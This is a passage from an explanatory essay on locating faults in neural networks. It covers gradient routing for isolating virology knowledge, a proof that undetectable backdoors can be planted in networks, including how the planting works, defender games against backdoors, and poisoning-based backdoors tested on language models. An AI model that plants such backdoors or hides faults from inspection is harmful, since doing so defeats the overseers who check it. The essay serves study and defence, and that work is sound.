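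Roland and colleagues also trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. With the virology modules off, larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on virology. They caution that larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. They ran each of the two largest sizes only once. Small adapters trained on top of a filtered model did about as well as modules in the main comparison, but worse when several were active together.

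The researchers measured only how well the models predict text, and they don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns such a model into a chat assistant. Anthropic says that it has not applied the method to any Claude model, and that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

Assigning locations is a good answer to the claim that locations change between runs. A developer who trains a modular model from a new seed knows in advance which modules to check for virology. She can also watch those modules for unusual activity before the model has written anything harmful, which Cloud and colleagues suggest as a use for gradient routing.

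But the developer first has to say which data matter, and she chooses virology because of what a model could do with it. In one of Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the trainers couldn't set the masks without observing behaviour directly. An agent learned to walk to either of two squares on a small grid, one wanted and one unwanted. When the trainers could see which square it had reached, they sent the update to a separate module for that square. Using only the module for the wanted square then produced an agent that mostly went there, even when the trainers had seen the outcome in as few as 1% of cases.

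Assigning a location also doesn't show whether the neurons there work properly. Suppose Alibaba had routed every minus sign to a few chosen neurons while training Qwen. Developers would know which neurons produced the minus signs, but the same neurons would presumably produce both correct and incorrect ones. Alibaba would also have had to suspect a problem with signs before training began. Absorption relaxes this requirement a little, since a region can pick up related material that nobody labelled, but somebody still has to choose the examples it starts from.

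### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Gradient routing makes a fault easier to locate, but an attacker may want to hide one. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that an attacker can do this completely in some networks. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company can plant a backdoor that lets it reverse any decision by slightly changing the application, and the bank can't detect the backdoor even with all the weights and the training data.

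One version of the proof concerns a network with a single hidden layer, whose first weights are random and stay fixed during training. Each hidden neuron computes

cos(2π(g · x + b))

where x is the application, g is the neuron's list of random weights and b is a random number. Training sets only how much each neuron counts towards the final sum, whose sign is the decision.

The company picks a secret vector k and generates the "random" weights so that g · k is close to a whole number plus a half for every neuron. To reverse a decision, it adds k to the application. If g · k is 3.5, the angle inside the cosine grows by three and a half turns, and the cosine changes sign. Because this happens in every neuron, the sum also changes sign, and a refusal becomes an approval.

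The altered weights look random to anyone who doesn't know k. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any efficient program that could tell them from ordinary random weights would also solve certain lattice problems that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. The result depends on that belief, on the company controlling the random numbers, and on the type of network. Goldwasser and colleagues have a similar result for a network with one layer of ReLU neurons, but they leave open whether either backdoor could survive further training. According to Khilar, later researchers have extended undetectability to pretrained image networks.

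The proof applies to watching behaviour as well as inspecting weights, since the bank can also run the network on as many applications as it can and will still learn nothing. One observed failure would change this, because anyone who obtained the same application before and after the company altered it could subtract one from the other and recover k.

### When a defender can win

The bank has to judge a model without knowing which input to worry about. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied an easier task, in which the defender also sees one suspicious input. They describe it as a game:

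1. An attacker chooses an original model and the distribution that inputs come from.
2. Chance picks one input from this distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker makes an altered model that answers differently on the trigger and on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original model with a random input or the altered model with the trigger, and has to say which.

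The defender sees the model's full description. The trigger is chosen at random because, if the attacker chose it, the original and altered models could be mirror images of each other and no defender could tell them apart.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is, up to a constant factor in the last term,

max(½, 1 − VC × ε)

VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible a class of models is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a model for every possible pattern of yes and no answers. If VC is 1,000 and the altered model differs on one input in a million, the product is 0.001 and the defender nearly always wins. If the altered model differs on one input in a thousand, the product is 1 and the formula gives no guarantee better than guessing.

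The defender's winning strategy is to train new models on samples of the suspect model's ordinary answers, then run them on the suspicious input. Because an altered model so rarely differs from the original, the samples will seldom include a changed answer, and the new models will usually give the original model's answer. If most of them give a different answer from the suspect model, the defender concludes that the input is a trigger. This method uses the suspect model's behaviour, but it doesn't need an example of an earlier failure.

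A defender with limited time can do the same for any class of models that an efficient algorithm can learn. Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small logical circuits. The proof assumes that attackers can scramble a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from.

The paper's most interesting case for the sceptic is the decision tree, a model that asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input to reach an answer. The defence counts the questions the tree asks about a suspicious input and flags the input if there are too many. If all inputs are equally likely, only about one in a million reaches any particular answer that is 20 questions deep. In a tree with 1,000 possible answers, at most about 0.1% of inputs can go that deep. Ordinary inputs therefore rarely go that deep, but an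 input containing a trigger that affects very few inputs usually has to. The defender needs no other examples of the tree's behaviour.

This is a real case of finding a sign of tampering in a model's structure, but the defender detects only that the input takes a rare path. Rarity is suspicious here because of the game's assumptions that the original model was acceptable and that somebody changed it. A decision tree that nobody has tampered with might also contain a rare path, such as a series of 20 questions that identifies a rare disease.

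### Faults that nobody planted

Backdoors that enter through training data are more limited than those an attacker builds into the weights. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who supply a rule for recognising triggers only through the labels on poisoned examples. If training can install the rule from those examples, it is also a method for learning the rule, so a defender with as many labelled examples can recover it by running the same procedure.

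Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the key was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard to learn.

Faults from ordinary training resemble this case more than the bank's, because nobody chose the weights to hide a fault. So the proofs of undetectability give no reason to think that such faults are hidden. But the positive results don't show how to find them. The defender's game requires an acceptable original model that differs from the faulty one on very few inputs, and no such original exists for the GPT-2 models that failed every time they had to close four parentheses.

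Kaneko's defender needs examples sorted into triggers and non-triggers. For an ordinary fault, that means examples of the model failing and succeeding. The defender recovers a rule that predicts which inputs cause the failure, but the rule doesn't identify the components responsible.
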